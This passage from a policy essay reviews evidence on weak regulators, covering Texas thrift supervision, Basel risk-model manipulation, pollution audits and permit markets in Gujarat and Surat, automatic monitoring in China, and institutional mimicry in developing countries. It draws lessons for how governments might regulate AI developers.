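The United States offers a more convincing test, because a political decision there inadvertently removed most of the supervisors in one region without changing the rules. In 1983 the government moved a regional office that supervised savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, from Arkansas to Dallas, as Texas politicians had wanted since the 1950s. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of 48 supervision employees quit, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

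Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017) compared these thrifts with thrifts in other districts that faced identical regulations. The ones that had lost their examiners took on much more risk, and more of them failed. In 1986 the national board sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) adds that the failures cost more because an understaffed supervisor took longer to close insolvent institutions.

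This is much stronger causal evidence than a comparison of countries, since the thrifts didn't choose to lose their examiners and the law was the same everywhere. It also helps explain why supervisory power did so little in the cross-country studies. Supervisors' statutory powers hadn't changed in Texas or Arkansas, but thrifts there behaved differently because, in the subversion model's terms, the chance of detection had collapsed when they lost their examiners.

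Other American studies have similar findings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) reports that banks increased their leverage (they borrowed more relative to their own capital) after regulators closed field offices, and that the effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between a bank and its supervisor. It suggests that nearby examiners pick up information that doesn't appear in financial statements. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less.

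The Texas case is a limited guide for a new regulator because the national board could fix the shortage in weeks only because other districts had trained examiners to lend. A country whose whole supervisory agency is inexperienced has no one to borrow, at least at home. The case also can't show whether rules without examiners were worse than no rules, since every thrift in the comparison faced the same rules.

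### Checking banks' own risk models

Even a well-staffed supervisor can struggle if the rules depend on calculations that only the firm can do. The Basel Committee's first international standard, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. It sorted assets into a few broad categories, each with its own risk weight. Consumer loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank with 100 million in consumer loans needed 8 million in capital.

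The second version, Basel II, published by the committee in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate the riskiness of loans if their supervisor approved. If a bank's estimates brought the average weight on those loans down to 60%, it needed only 4.8 million in capital. The committee wanted capital to follow risk more closely, and hoped the process would improve banks' modelling and their communication with supervisors. The rule also gave banks a reason to produce low estimates.

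*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries that received approval to use their own risk models. After approval, risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

Banks may have reported less risk because they had switched to safer loans, because the old categories had overstated the risk, or because their models contained honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche looked for patterns that would distinguish these explanations from manipulation. The fall in reported risk was concentrated among banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from it. Among banks that later failed or needed rescuing, reported risk rose beforehand at those using the standard weights but not at those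 using their own models. At weakly capitalised banks using their own models, it fell.

The fall was also larger in countries where the supervisor had many model-using banks to oversee, as we'd expect if supervisors were stretched. It was smaller where external audit was strong. The measure of audit strength includes whether auditors must report misconduct to the supervisor and whether the supervisor can take legal action against them. A third-party audit may therefore make up for some of a regulator's lack of capacity, provided that the auditor answers to the regulator as well as to the client.

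None of this proves intent at any particular bank, and the sample was too small to control properly for the types of loan each bank held. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude only that manipulation accounts for part of the decline. But their 2012 paper, also called *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, supports simpler rules. It compared the risk-weighted ratio with a plain ratio of capital to total assets, which doesn't depend on a model. When the risk of a crisis was high, the plain ratio predicted more reliably which banks would fail.

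Penalties didn't solve the problem either. Sizova (2022), in *Banks Next Top Model*, collected data on banks' revisions to their risk models and found that the actual penalties gave banks little incentive to improve the models and didn't deter misreporting.

AI regulators would be in a similar position if their rules relied on developers' own safety tests. A supervisor in this position can check more, require a cruder measure that is harder to manipulate, or stop allowing self-assessment. The Basel Committee eventually moved towards the last option. According to VoxEU, it proposed in March 2016 ending banks' use of internal models for some exposures, including loans to financial institutions.

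Supervisors' capacity didn't catch up after the 2008 financial crisis. Anginer, Bertay and colleagues (2019), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis*, report the fifth round of the World Bank survey that Barth and colleagues started, which covered 160 jurisdictions. Between 2010 and 2016, rules became more numerous and more complex, but countries whose banks grew faster didn't add supervisors any faster. In the high-income countries of the OECD, the average share of supervisors with more than ten years' experience fell from 45% to 34%, and average on-the-job training fell from 48 hours to 34. Part of the fall may reflect the transfer of staff to the European Central Bank in 2014. In developing countries, by contrast, supervisors became more experienced over the same years.

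Changes to capital rules were equally mixed. Countries that had been through the crisis raised their ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by 2.8 percentage points more than other countries did. But they also loosened the definition of top-quality capital more, which accounts for some of the apparent progress, and their ratios of equity to total assets did not improve significantly more than those of other countries.

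### Holding back the activity

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied the crises that followed liberalisation and recommended that governments free banks gradually, weigh the benefits of each further step against its risks, and start work on institutions early, since strong ones take time to build. This is advice to delay freeing banks, and it doesn't support delaying supervision once banks are already free. Texas suggests what happens when supervision is delayed in that situation.

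The AI industry is already growing, so waiting to regulate it resembles freeing banks before their supervisors are ready. Anyone who cites banking to justify postponing AI rules has to explain why governments should delay the rules rather than the industry's growth.

The comparison is imperfect because a government that already controlled its banks could hold them back by doing nothing, while a government that wanted to hold back AI would have to impose and enforce new restrictions. Some restrictions are easier to enforce than others. Even a weak state can probably check an interest-rate cap, since it is a plain number. Limits on banks' foreign-currency risk were harder to enforce, and Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache note that banks often got around them.

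Barth and colleagues also found evidence against restricting banks' activities. Countries that kept banks out of securities, insurance and property had less developed banking systems and, if anything, more crises, perhaps because their banks couldn't spread their risks. They looked for signs that restrictions helped where supervision was weak and found none. A ban on selling insurance is different from a cap on interest rates, so these findings don't directly contradict the results on liberalisation. But they mean "restrict until ready" isn't a safe rule for every kind of restriction.

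Holding an industry back can also slow growth, and Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to estimate by how much. In countries whose controls had been so tight that real interest rates were negative, liberalisation was beneficial on balance even when a crisis came with it. The larger financial sector added an estimated 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. In countries with milder controls, the harm a crisis did to the financial sector roughly offset the gains. They call these estimates tentative, and the method was crude, but the trade-off is real and applies to AI as well. The more a country stands to gain from AI, the more it loses by slowing AI down until its regulators catch up. But countries can recover from a banking crisis, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe with no recovery will reasonably accept a much longer delay.

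## Evidence from pollution control in India and China

Most of the banking evidence compares countries whose governments chose their own policies, but pollution control offers more rigorous tests. In Gujarat, India, the environmental regulator let economists assign factories at random to different kinds of enforcement. India is also a good place to study whether weak regulators should hold back, because its pollution limits are strict on paper but many factories ignore them.

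### Air rules and water rules under the same boards

India's Water Act of 1974 and Air Act of 1981 made the same bodies, a central pollution control board and a board in each state, responsible for enforcing both sets of rules. *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India* (Greenstone and Hanna, 2014) compares the results of the air and water rules. It uses pollution readings from 1986 to 2007, for the air in about 140 cities and the rivers in 424, and identifies when each city came under each policy.

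In 1995 India's Supreme Court required catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, on new petrol cars in Delhi, Mumbai, Kolkata and Chennai. The requirement spread to 45 more cities in 1998. The court also ordered 17 cities to draw up plans to reduce air pollution, which could include cleaner fuels, new bypass roads and limits on industry. The main water policy, the National River Conservation Plan, covers 164 cities on 35 rivers and focuses on sewage treatment.

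Converters became compulsory in cities where the air was already getting worse, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Greenstone and Hanna removed permanent differences between cities and nationwide trends, and fitted this equation to the remaining gap between cities with and without a policy:

*gap* = π₀ + π₁ × *after* + π₂ × *t* + π₃ × (*after* × *t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a city adopted the policy, and *after* is 1 once the policy is in force and 0 before. π₂ is the adopting cities' existing trend, π₁ is any sudden jump, and π₃ is any change in the trend. The effect after five years is π₁ + 5π₃. For the effect of converters on airborne particles, this is 5.6 − (5 × 10.8), a fall of a little over 48 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the old trend. That is 19% of the national average in the late 1980s.

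| Pollutant | Effect of converters after five years (micrograms per cubic metre) | Effect of action plans after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | −48.6, significant | −0.2, not significant |
| Sulphur dioxide | −13.5, significant | −1.7, not significant |
| Nitrogen dioxide | −4.4, not significant | −9.8, borderline |

The figures for the action plans are extrapolations, because that part of the analysis stops three years after adoption. The river plan didn't improve any of the three measures of water quality, and by some estimates dissolved oxygen, which fish need, got worse.

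India's air rules succeeded mainly through catalytic converters, and the evidence is strongest for particles. Greenstone and Hanna looked for the year in which each pollution trend changed. The trend in particles changed in the second year after adoption, which makes sense for a rule that applies only to new cars. The evidence is weaker for sulphur dioxide, because its trend changed the year before adoption and the gas comes mostly from power stations.

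Greenstone and Hanna cautiously attribute the difference between air and water to public demand. Outdoor air pollution causes about ten times as many early deaths worldwide as unsafe water and sanitation. Middle-class families can also boil their water or buy it bottled, but they have no similar protection from polluted air. Between 1986 and 2007, the *Times of India* mentioned air pollution about three times as often as water pollution. On this account, citizens who wanted clean air filed lawsuits that brought in the Supreme Court, which has a much better reputation than the pollution boards.

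If this is right, converters should have worked better where people cared more about the air. Greenstone and Hanna split the cities in half by literacy, and again by how often the newspaper mentioned air pollution in their state. Five of the six differences were in the expected direction, but only one, for sulphur dioxide, was statistically significant. At 31.65 micrograms, it was larger than the average concentration in the whole sample (17.3), which makes it hard to take at face value. Greenstone and Hanna accept that the test doesn't justify a definitive conclusion.

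The explanation has another problem. Greenstone and Hanna themselves report that the public welcomed the action plans more warmly than the converters, partly because the unleaded petrol that converters need was not reliably available until 2000. Yet the converters cut pollution, and the action plans mostly didn't.

The design of the policies may explain as much as demand does. In the first four cities, the government refused to register new cars without converters, so officials only had to check for one part at a time when the owner needed the registration. The river plan relied on several agencies to build expensive sewage works with no dedicated source of money. By March 2009, 152 of its 165 towns had approval to build treatment capacity, but construction had started in only 82. This contrast fits the evidence from the US Clean Water Act that rules about installed equipment are hard to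 subvert, although some Indian car owners allegedly had their converters removed.

Public demand may well have mattered, since it helped get the court involved, but Greenstone and Hanna's data don't prove it. Their results are evidence against the view that a country with weak pollution boards can't regulate pollution.

### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat responded to failing government inspections by requiring third-party audits of the more polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred audit firms from keeping the same client for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

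The safeguards didn't work. Auditors and factories told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably took no measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

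- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

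Under the old rules, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one set with its audits under the other. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution. They reported it more honestly when the factory no longer chose and paid them and somebody checked their work.

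About six months after the last audit, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules. This reduction was modest relative to the differences between factories, but most of it came from the dirtiest ones.

Honest audits could have this effect only because the regulator could punish what they revealed. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the sampled factories. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat's regulator lacked reliable information more than legal authority, and better audits would presumably do much less for a regulator that can't impose penalties.

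The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. Repeat readings wouldn't help much if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients, and a randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. A government that copied only random assignment would be relying on a change the experiment didn't test by itself.

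### Doubling the inspections

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more inspections by the same regulator would improve compliance. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted five times the legal limit.

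The regulator already had a rough idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits were therefore less likely to reach the worst offenders. And because the regulator kept its costly penalties for extreme cases, a citation for an ordinary violation did little harm to a plant. The 2014 version estimates that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection in the control group.

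In terms of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the extra visits raised *p* mainly for violations where *F* was close to zero, so plants had little more reason to comply than before.

Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator inspects and punishes. In their simulations, the inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result is less secure than the experimental one because it depends on the model. Still, it is some evidence against the advice to bind weak agencies with tight rules. Gujarat's regulator enforced the rules unevenly, but its inspectors' judgement about where to go was useful. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew too little about plants' pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

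### Monitors and a market in Surat

The economists and the regulator spent most of the next decade on better monitoring. In 2010 they discussed a market in pollution permits, which would need monitors that continuously measure what leaves a chimney. India had no technical standards for these monitors until a national panel that included one of the economists wrote them in 2013. Gujarat's regulator ordered monitors for plants in Surat the same year. The rollout finished only in 2019, according to a 2023 draft by Greenstone and colleagues, and getting plants to keep the monitors running was harder than installing them.

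*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run before the market opened, in which the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. Under Indian rules, only samples taken in person could justify a penalty. The regulator could use the monitors' readings to decide where to send inspectors, but the readings were of little use because it couldn't fine plants based on them.

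The market experiment began in September 2019 with 318 large coal-burning plants, all of which had to install monitors. The regulator randomly assigned 162 to the market and left the other 156 under the old system, in which inspectors occasionally measured the concentration of particles in a chimney. Since both groups had monitors, the experiment compared two ways of using much the same technology.

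The market was a cap-and-trade scheme, like the EU's carbon market. The regulator capped the plants' total emissions and issued permits, each for one kilogram of particles. It gave away 80% of the permits in proportion to the size of each plant's boilers and heaters, and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade permits with each other. At the end of each four-to-six-week period, a plant without enough permits had to pay 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short, compared with a permit price of 5 to 16 rupees. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance.

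In the first period, two plants had too few permits to cover their emissions. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, and had never paid its deposit. The regulator shut it down until it paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each kilogram not covered by a permit. That was more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. The plant reopened two weeks later, and after that only a few plants ever lacked enough permits.

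Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, 66% of the same plants had met the old standard, as had 72% of the comparison plants. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a plant met the old standard by keeping its smoke below a fixed concentration, whereas in the market it could emit more and buy permits to cover it. The 99% falls to 97% without the extra permits that the regulator gave plants after the Covid lockdown because the system had wrongly assumed high emissions at closed plants.

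Actual emissions are better evidence, and plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the comparison plants. The estimate depends on how Greenstone and colleagues filled gaps in the monitoring data, which were larger among the comparison plants. For plants in the market, the regulator filled gaps with punitively high emissions figures, so switching off a monitor was expensive. Comparison plants had no such incentive to keep their monitors on, though most of them were reporting by the end.

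### How the regulator corrected its cap

Part of the fall in emissions came from a stricter limit. When the regulator set the first cap, it had no good data on the plants' total emissions, so it assumed that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted at the highest legal concentration. This gave a cap of 280 tonnes a month. Monitoring soon showed that this was far too generous, and low permit prices showed that plants could clean up cheaply. The regulator cut the cap to 200 tonnes in the second period, 180 in the third and 170 from the fourth onwards, 39% below the original.

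Inspections would have been a poor way to discover this mistake, because an inspector samples a chimney for about half an hour, which gives little indication of how much dust the plant emits in a month. The monitors revealed the error within weeks, and the regulator had the power to correct it without a new law. An AI regulator that has to set a threshold before it has good data could use the same arrangement if companies must report the quantity the threshold limits.

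Greenstone and colleagues estimated the plants' cleanup costs from their 8,433 bids to buy or sell permits. A plant should not pay more for a permit to emit a kilogram than it would cost to avoid emitting it, so its costs can be inferred from its bids. For the same total emissions, the market cut the running costs of pollution control by 11%, because plants that could clean up cheaply did more of it and sold their spare permits to other plants.

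The monitors cost about $5,000 per plant each year, far more than the estimated $648 per plant saved in running costs if emissions fell by 30%. Extending the market to all 906 eligible plants in Surat would therefore have a net cost of about $3.9 million a year. Greenstone and colleagues value the longer lives that would result at 26 to 215 times that amount, depending on how much particles shorten lives. Even at the low end, the health benefits easily justify the monitors, but industry as a whole would pay more than before.

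Greenstone and colleagues think compliance was high because fines were certain and proportional to the shortfall. Under the old system, the regulator could close a plant but rarely did, and a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear. This supports Glaeser and Shleifer's case for modest, frequent fines. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the trading, though. A fixed monthly limit for each plant, with the same monitors and automatic fines, might have cut emissions just as much at a higher cost.

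### Automatic readings in China

Private auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution because they had an incentive to please their clients. Local officials in China had a similar incentive to misreport, because the central government judged them partly on pollution readings that they supplied themselves. The central government then began replacing these with automatic readings sent directly to it.

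*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) measured how automatic monitoring changed reported pollution. Cities switched on different days, and the study made 654 comparisons of readings from just before and just after a switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Changing the equipment would not itself raise pollution, so the old readings had been too low, by about a quarter if the automatic readings were right.

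Some of that gap may reflect poor measurement rather than lying. But poorer cities and more polluted ones understated their pollution more, and officials in the dirtiest cities had the most reason to lie. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that residents would have protected themselves more with accurate figures earlier.

China is not usually considered a weak state, but its central government still couldn't get accurate pollution data from its own officials. Automatic monitors helped because the central government wanted to know the actual pollution levels and local officials were the obstacle. The monitors would help less with a captured regulator, which could buy the same equipment and ignore the results.

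### From smoke to AI models

Gujarat's regulator got poor results from one set of rules and good results from another, without first becoming a much stronger agency. Who pays the auditors, how much of the monitoring is automated, and how much discretion officials have can matter as much as a regulator's starting strength. Discretion helped when officials chose which plants to inspect, but it did harm when they decided whether to punish ordinary violations, because plants learned that they would usually go unpunished. A weak AI regulator might therefore keep its freedom to choose which companies to investigate but give up its freedom to waive fines for missed reports.

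The lesson about audits applies most directly to AI. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators is doing what Gujarat's factories did with their auditors before the experiment, when rotation limits and the threat of losing a licence did not make the auditors honest.

However, the regulator had a lot of outside help. The economists raised the money for the auditors' fees, helped write the market's rules, trained the plants and sat on the committee that supervised the market. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes) also credits the researchers with promoting the audit results inside government. So the experiments show what a weak regulator can do with outside expertise, and a government without such partners might do worse. The reforms did outlast the trials. According to a summary by Greenstone and colleagues,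 the regulator later brought the comparison plants into the Surat market and opened a second market in Ahmedabad.

Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risks of an AI model. A monitor records it in kilograms, and experts broadly agree that more is worse. There is no comparable unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and test results depend on how hard the tester tries. A regulator could automatically check simpler facts, such as whether a developer filed an incident report on time, but those facts are less directly related to the harm.

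Regulating a convenient substitute for the harm has its own dangers. Greenstone and colleagues mention an earlier market in Chile that was supposed to limit particle emissions but, because monitoring was poor, limited the capacity of plants' boilers instead. Plants got no credit for cleaning their smoke, and the market disbanded after many switched to natural gas. Rules that single out AI models by the computing power used to train them have a similar weakness, since a developer can make a model safer without using less computing power.

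## Evidence from institutional reform in poorer countries

The reforms in Gujarat worked after economists had spent years fitting the rules to one regulator. Governments in poorer countries often move faster by adopting a rich country's laws and agencies more or less whole, with encouragement from aid donors. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, development researchers at Harvard and the World Bank, think this usually fails and can leave a government less capable than before. Their argument is the best one against importing advanced rules early, and it matters for AI because some countries are now borrowing from the EU's AI Act.

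### Copying the look of an institution

Nearly every country has agreed to return undeliverable international letters within 30 days. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes an experiment in which four economists posted ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days. Twenty-five countries, including Egypt, Ghana and Honduras, returned none in that time. The rule can't explain these differences, since it was the same everywhere.

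Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, explain how a government can keep adopting good rules without getting better at carrying them out. They use "isomorphic mimicry", a term borrowed from the sociology of organisations, to mean copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. An agency can win support by getting results or by resembling agencies that do. If nobody measures results, resemblance is safer, because a manager who fails while following international best practice has an excuse that one who fails while trying something new lacks. Donors make this worse when they pay for new laws and training sessions, which are easy to count.

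After its civil war, Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern information system to track government money. Donors grade countries on how well they manage public money, and in Africa only South Africa and Mauritius scored higher than Mozambique. But Mozambique averaged a B for its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. Its budget documents were exemplary, while internal audit was weak and powerful state-owned companies reported little about their spending. Ministry officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have.

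The gap between a B and a C isn't a disaster, and Pritchett and colleagues themselves call the country's progress impressive. The new system also moved money more efficiently than before. A starker example is the Solomon Islands, where an international mission paid for a modern courthouse that was used only twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

### Giving an agency more than it can carry

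"Premature load bearing" means giving an institution tasks it can't yet carry out, so that it fails. In *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, Pritchett (2019) describes a government adopting a demanding law and officials coming under so much pressure not to enforce it that overlooking violations becomes normal. Few people then have a reason to fix the problem. A firm can get its own exemption more easily than it can lobby for a better law, the campaigners who won the law don't want it relaxed, and politicians enjoy deciding who has to obey it.

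The best data on this come from construction permits. The World Bank estimated how long a typical firm would need to get a permit if it followed the law, and separately asked firms that had built something how long they had waited. The legal process would have taken about 190 days in the average country, but firms typically waited around 30. In Sudan in 2014, the legal process would have taken 270 days, but 101 of 108 firms got their permit in under 15 days, and the median firm waited five.

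Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, compared countries by the share of firms that got a permit within about two weeks. A few of these quick permits may reflect efficient offices, but in a weak state most are probably deals with officials. In countries that scored below 4 on a ten-point scale of state capability, a longer legal process went with more quick permits, though it ought to mean fewer. Among the least capable countries with rules that were already strict, making them stricter went with a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of quick permits.

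This comparison of countries can't rule out that politicians who profit from waiving strict laws are responsible for both the laws and the deals. It also doesn't show that any permit office became less capable. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a more expensive legal requirement lowers compliance even if officials are as capable as before. Older customs data fit that reading. Pritchett and Sethi showed in 1994 that the duty Kenya and Pakistan collected on imports rose with the official rate until that rate reached about 60%, and then stopped rising.

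There is decent evidence that weak states don't enforce very demanding rules, but much less evidence that such rules destroy existing capacity. The distinction matters because a government can replace a rule that merely failed, but if its failure has left officials in the habit of selling exemptions, the replacement will probably fail too.

Pritchett and colleagues are also sceptical of training, the usual remedy. Better-trained staff may still be unable to carry out a policy that is far too ambitious for their organisation, even though a lack of skills is nearly always a plausible explanation for failure. This matters for the argument that governments should build capacity before regulating AI, because two years of hiring won't help much if the rule that follows needs an agency ten times the size.

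Most of their examples involve a huge number of decisions, such as those teachers make in millions of lessons. A regulator of frontier models deals with only a handful of companies, so it makes few decisions, though hard ones, and is less likely to be overwhelmed by volume. A law covering every employer that uses AI to screen job applicants is much closer to their examples. They also accept copying where one technical solution works everywhere, as with a vaccine. A standard test for a dangerous capability might be such a solution, but deciding how to respond to a bad result is not.

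### How slowly capability grows

Andrews and colleagues combined three indices of state capability into a scale from 0, the worst score on record (typically Somalia's), to 10, the best (typically Singapore's). They call capability strong if it scores above 6.5, a threshold slightly higher than Uruguay's score and well below the typical developed country's 8. Only eight of 102 historically developing countries scored above 6.5 in 2012, and most of those are small or rich in oil. Between 1996 and 2012, capability declined in 70 of the 102.

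For countries that were improving, the time needed to become strong is

*years* = (6.5 − *current score*) / *yearly growth*

Bangladesh scored 3.26 and was gaining 0.013 a year, so it would need about 250 years to become strong. (Andrews and colleagues give 244, presumably from unrounded figures.) Guatemala was getting worse, but we can roughly estimate an upper limit on its long-run progress. If it scored 2.5 at independence in 1839, close to the level of a failing state, it gained 0.0054 a year to reach 3.43 by 2012. At that rate, it would become strong in 2584. Even if it matched the fastest-improving tenth of countries, it would take until 2108.

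Andrews and colleagues stress that this is arithmetic and not a forecast. They conclude that only 13 of the 102 countries would be strong by 2100 on current trends, but their own country figures come to at least 16, since eight more would join the eight that already qualify. (Three fragile states were also rebounding quickly enough, though progress in two of them had already reversed.)

A bigger problem with the growth rates is that one of the two indices behind them ranks countries against each other each year, so a country can improve and still lose ground. Andrews and colleagues reply that the average country barely moved on the other indices either. All the indices rely heavily on perceptions, though, so it's hard to know how much of the stagnation is real.

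Some agencies also do far better than the national average, as in Fukuyama's Brazilian example. Andrews and colleagues point out that India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while struggling to provide basic schooling and health care, and they believe a single organisation can improve even when the rest of the country doesn't. A government could therefore build one good AI regulator far sooner than it could reform the whole state. If it postponed AI rules until the whole state was capable, it might never adopt any.

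India scored 4.61 on this scale, and the other governments writing most of the world's AI rules are in the middle or near the top. If Kar and colleagues' scale is comparable, strict rules have their perverse effect only in countries weaker than any of these. The main danger for these governments is a rule that a particular agency can't carry out, and national scores don't measure the capacity of individual agencies.

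### Basic controls before advanced ones

Allen Schick, an expert on public budgeting, made a related argument in 1998 in *Why Most Developing Countries Should Not Try New Zealand's Reforms*. In the late 1980s New Zealand gave the heads of government departments wide freedom over hiring and spending in return for signing contracts with ministers that specified what their departments would deliver. Other governments admired the results and wanted to copy the reforms.

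Schick thought New Zealand's reforms worked because its officials already followed rules and its government could enforce contracts. In many developing countries, officials run the government through informal understandings, and formal rules are partly for show. If managers there are free to spend as they like, some will steal. Schick therefore advised governments to control what they spend before they try to control what they achieve, account for cash before calculating costs, and make departments follow uniform rules before letting them write their own.

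Schick wanted governments to postpone flexible, performance-based management but to adopt basic controls, which are themselves binding rules, immediately. This fits Fukuyama's advice to give a weak agency a narrow mandate, and the American experience that a required filter is easier to enforce than a standard of harm. Gujarat is a partial exception, because a poorly informed regulator there still chose its inspections better than random selection did.

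The AI equivalent of the New Zealand model is a law under which each developer writes its own safety plan and the regulator judges whether it is good enough. Basel II gave banks similar freedom with their risk models, and some misused it even under experienced supervisors. Under the sequence Schick recommends, a new AI regulator would start with registration and incident reports and move on to judging safety plans later.

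### Setting up a regulator before selling a utility

In the early 1990s many Western advisers urged Eastern European governments to sell state companies quickly, assuming that the institutions a market needs would develop afterwards. Later advice was to build the institutions first. Economists have compared the two approaches in telephone and electricity privatisations, because some governments created a regulator before privatising and others didn't.

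*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten 1999) covers telecoms in 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. It uses fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove permanent differences between countries. Selling the state phone company was associated with fewer lines per person and less capacity to connect new customers, but selling it in a country with an independent regulator was associated with more capacity. Competition from mobile operators that the old monopoly didn't own was associated with more lines, more payphones and cheaper local calls.

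*Of Carts and Horses* (Wallsten, 2003) found that countries that set up a regulator before selling their phone companies had more investment and more fixed and mobile phones than countries that didn't. Investors also paid more for the companies, presumably because they had a better idea of the rules they would face.

*Competition, regulation and privatisation of electricity generation in Developing Countries*, by Yin-Fang Zhang, David Parker and Colin Kirkpatrick, covers 25 countries between 1985 and 2001. Setting up an independent regulator before privatising was associated with more electricity generation and more generating capacity, as was introducing competition first. Using data from 36 countries up to 2003, Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2008) found that neither privatisation nor regulation brought obvious gains on its own. The two together helped somewhat, and competition helped most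 clearly.

A government organised enough to create a regulator before a sale is probably also improving in other ways, and fixed effects can't control for those changes. The results are also about phone lines and power stations, so they tell us little about preventing harm. Finally, the studies record whether a country had a regulator, which the work on mimicry suggests is weak evidence that the regulator did anything.

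Still, these regulators were new, and many had never dealt with a private phone company. If the correlations reflect a real effect, a regulator can be useful before it is experienced, perhaps because companies and investors behave differently when they know somebody will set the rules. Someone who wants to wait for competent AI regulators has to explain why inexperienced ones wouldn't be useful in the same way.

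Private companies built most of the AI industry, so no government can now set up a regulator before the industry becomes private. The studies support creating the regulator early, but they can't show how strict its first rules should be.

### Central banks and the seesaw

Politicians who control a central bank can have it print money or keep interest rates low before an election, which tends to cause inflation. Many countries have tried to prevent this by making the bank legally independent. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) examines where such laws make a difference.

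On one account, governments adopt bad policies because somebody in power benefits from them. Where courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, policy is unlikely to be very bad, so reform changes little. Where almost nothing restrains politicians, they can ignore a new law. Reform should do most where these restraints are moderate, because politicians there would like to interfere but can't simply break the law.

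Acemoglu and colleagues found that central bank reforms reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians, but had little or no effect in countries with very strong or very weak constraints. In the countries where inflation fell, government spending tended to rise. They call this the seesaw effect, because politicians who lose one way of rewarding supporters find another.

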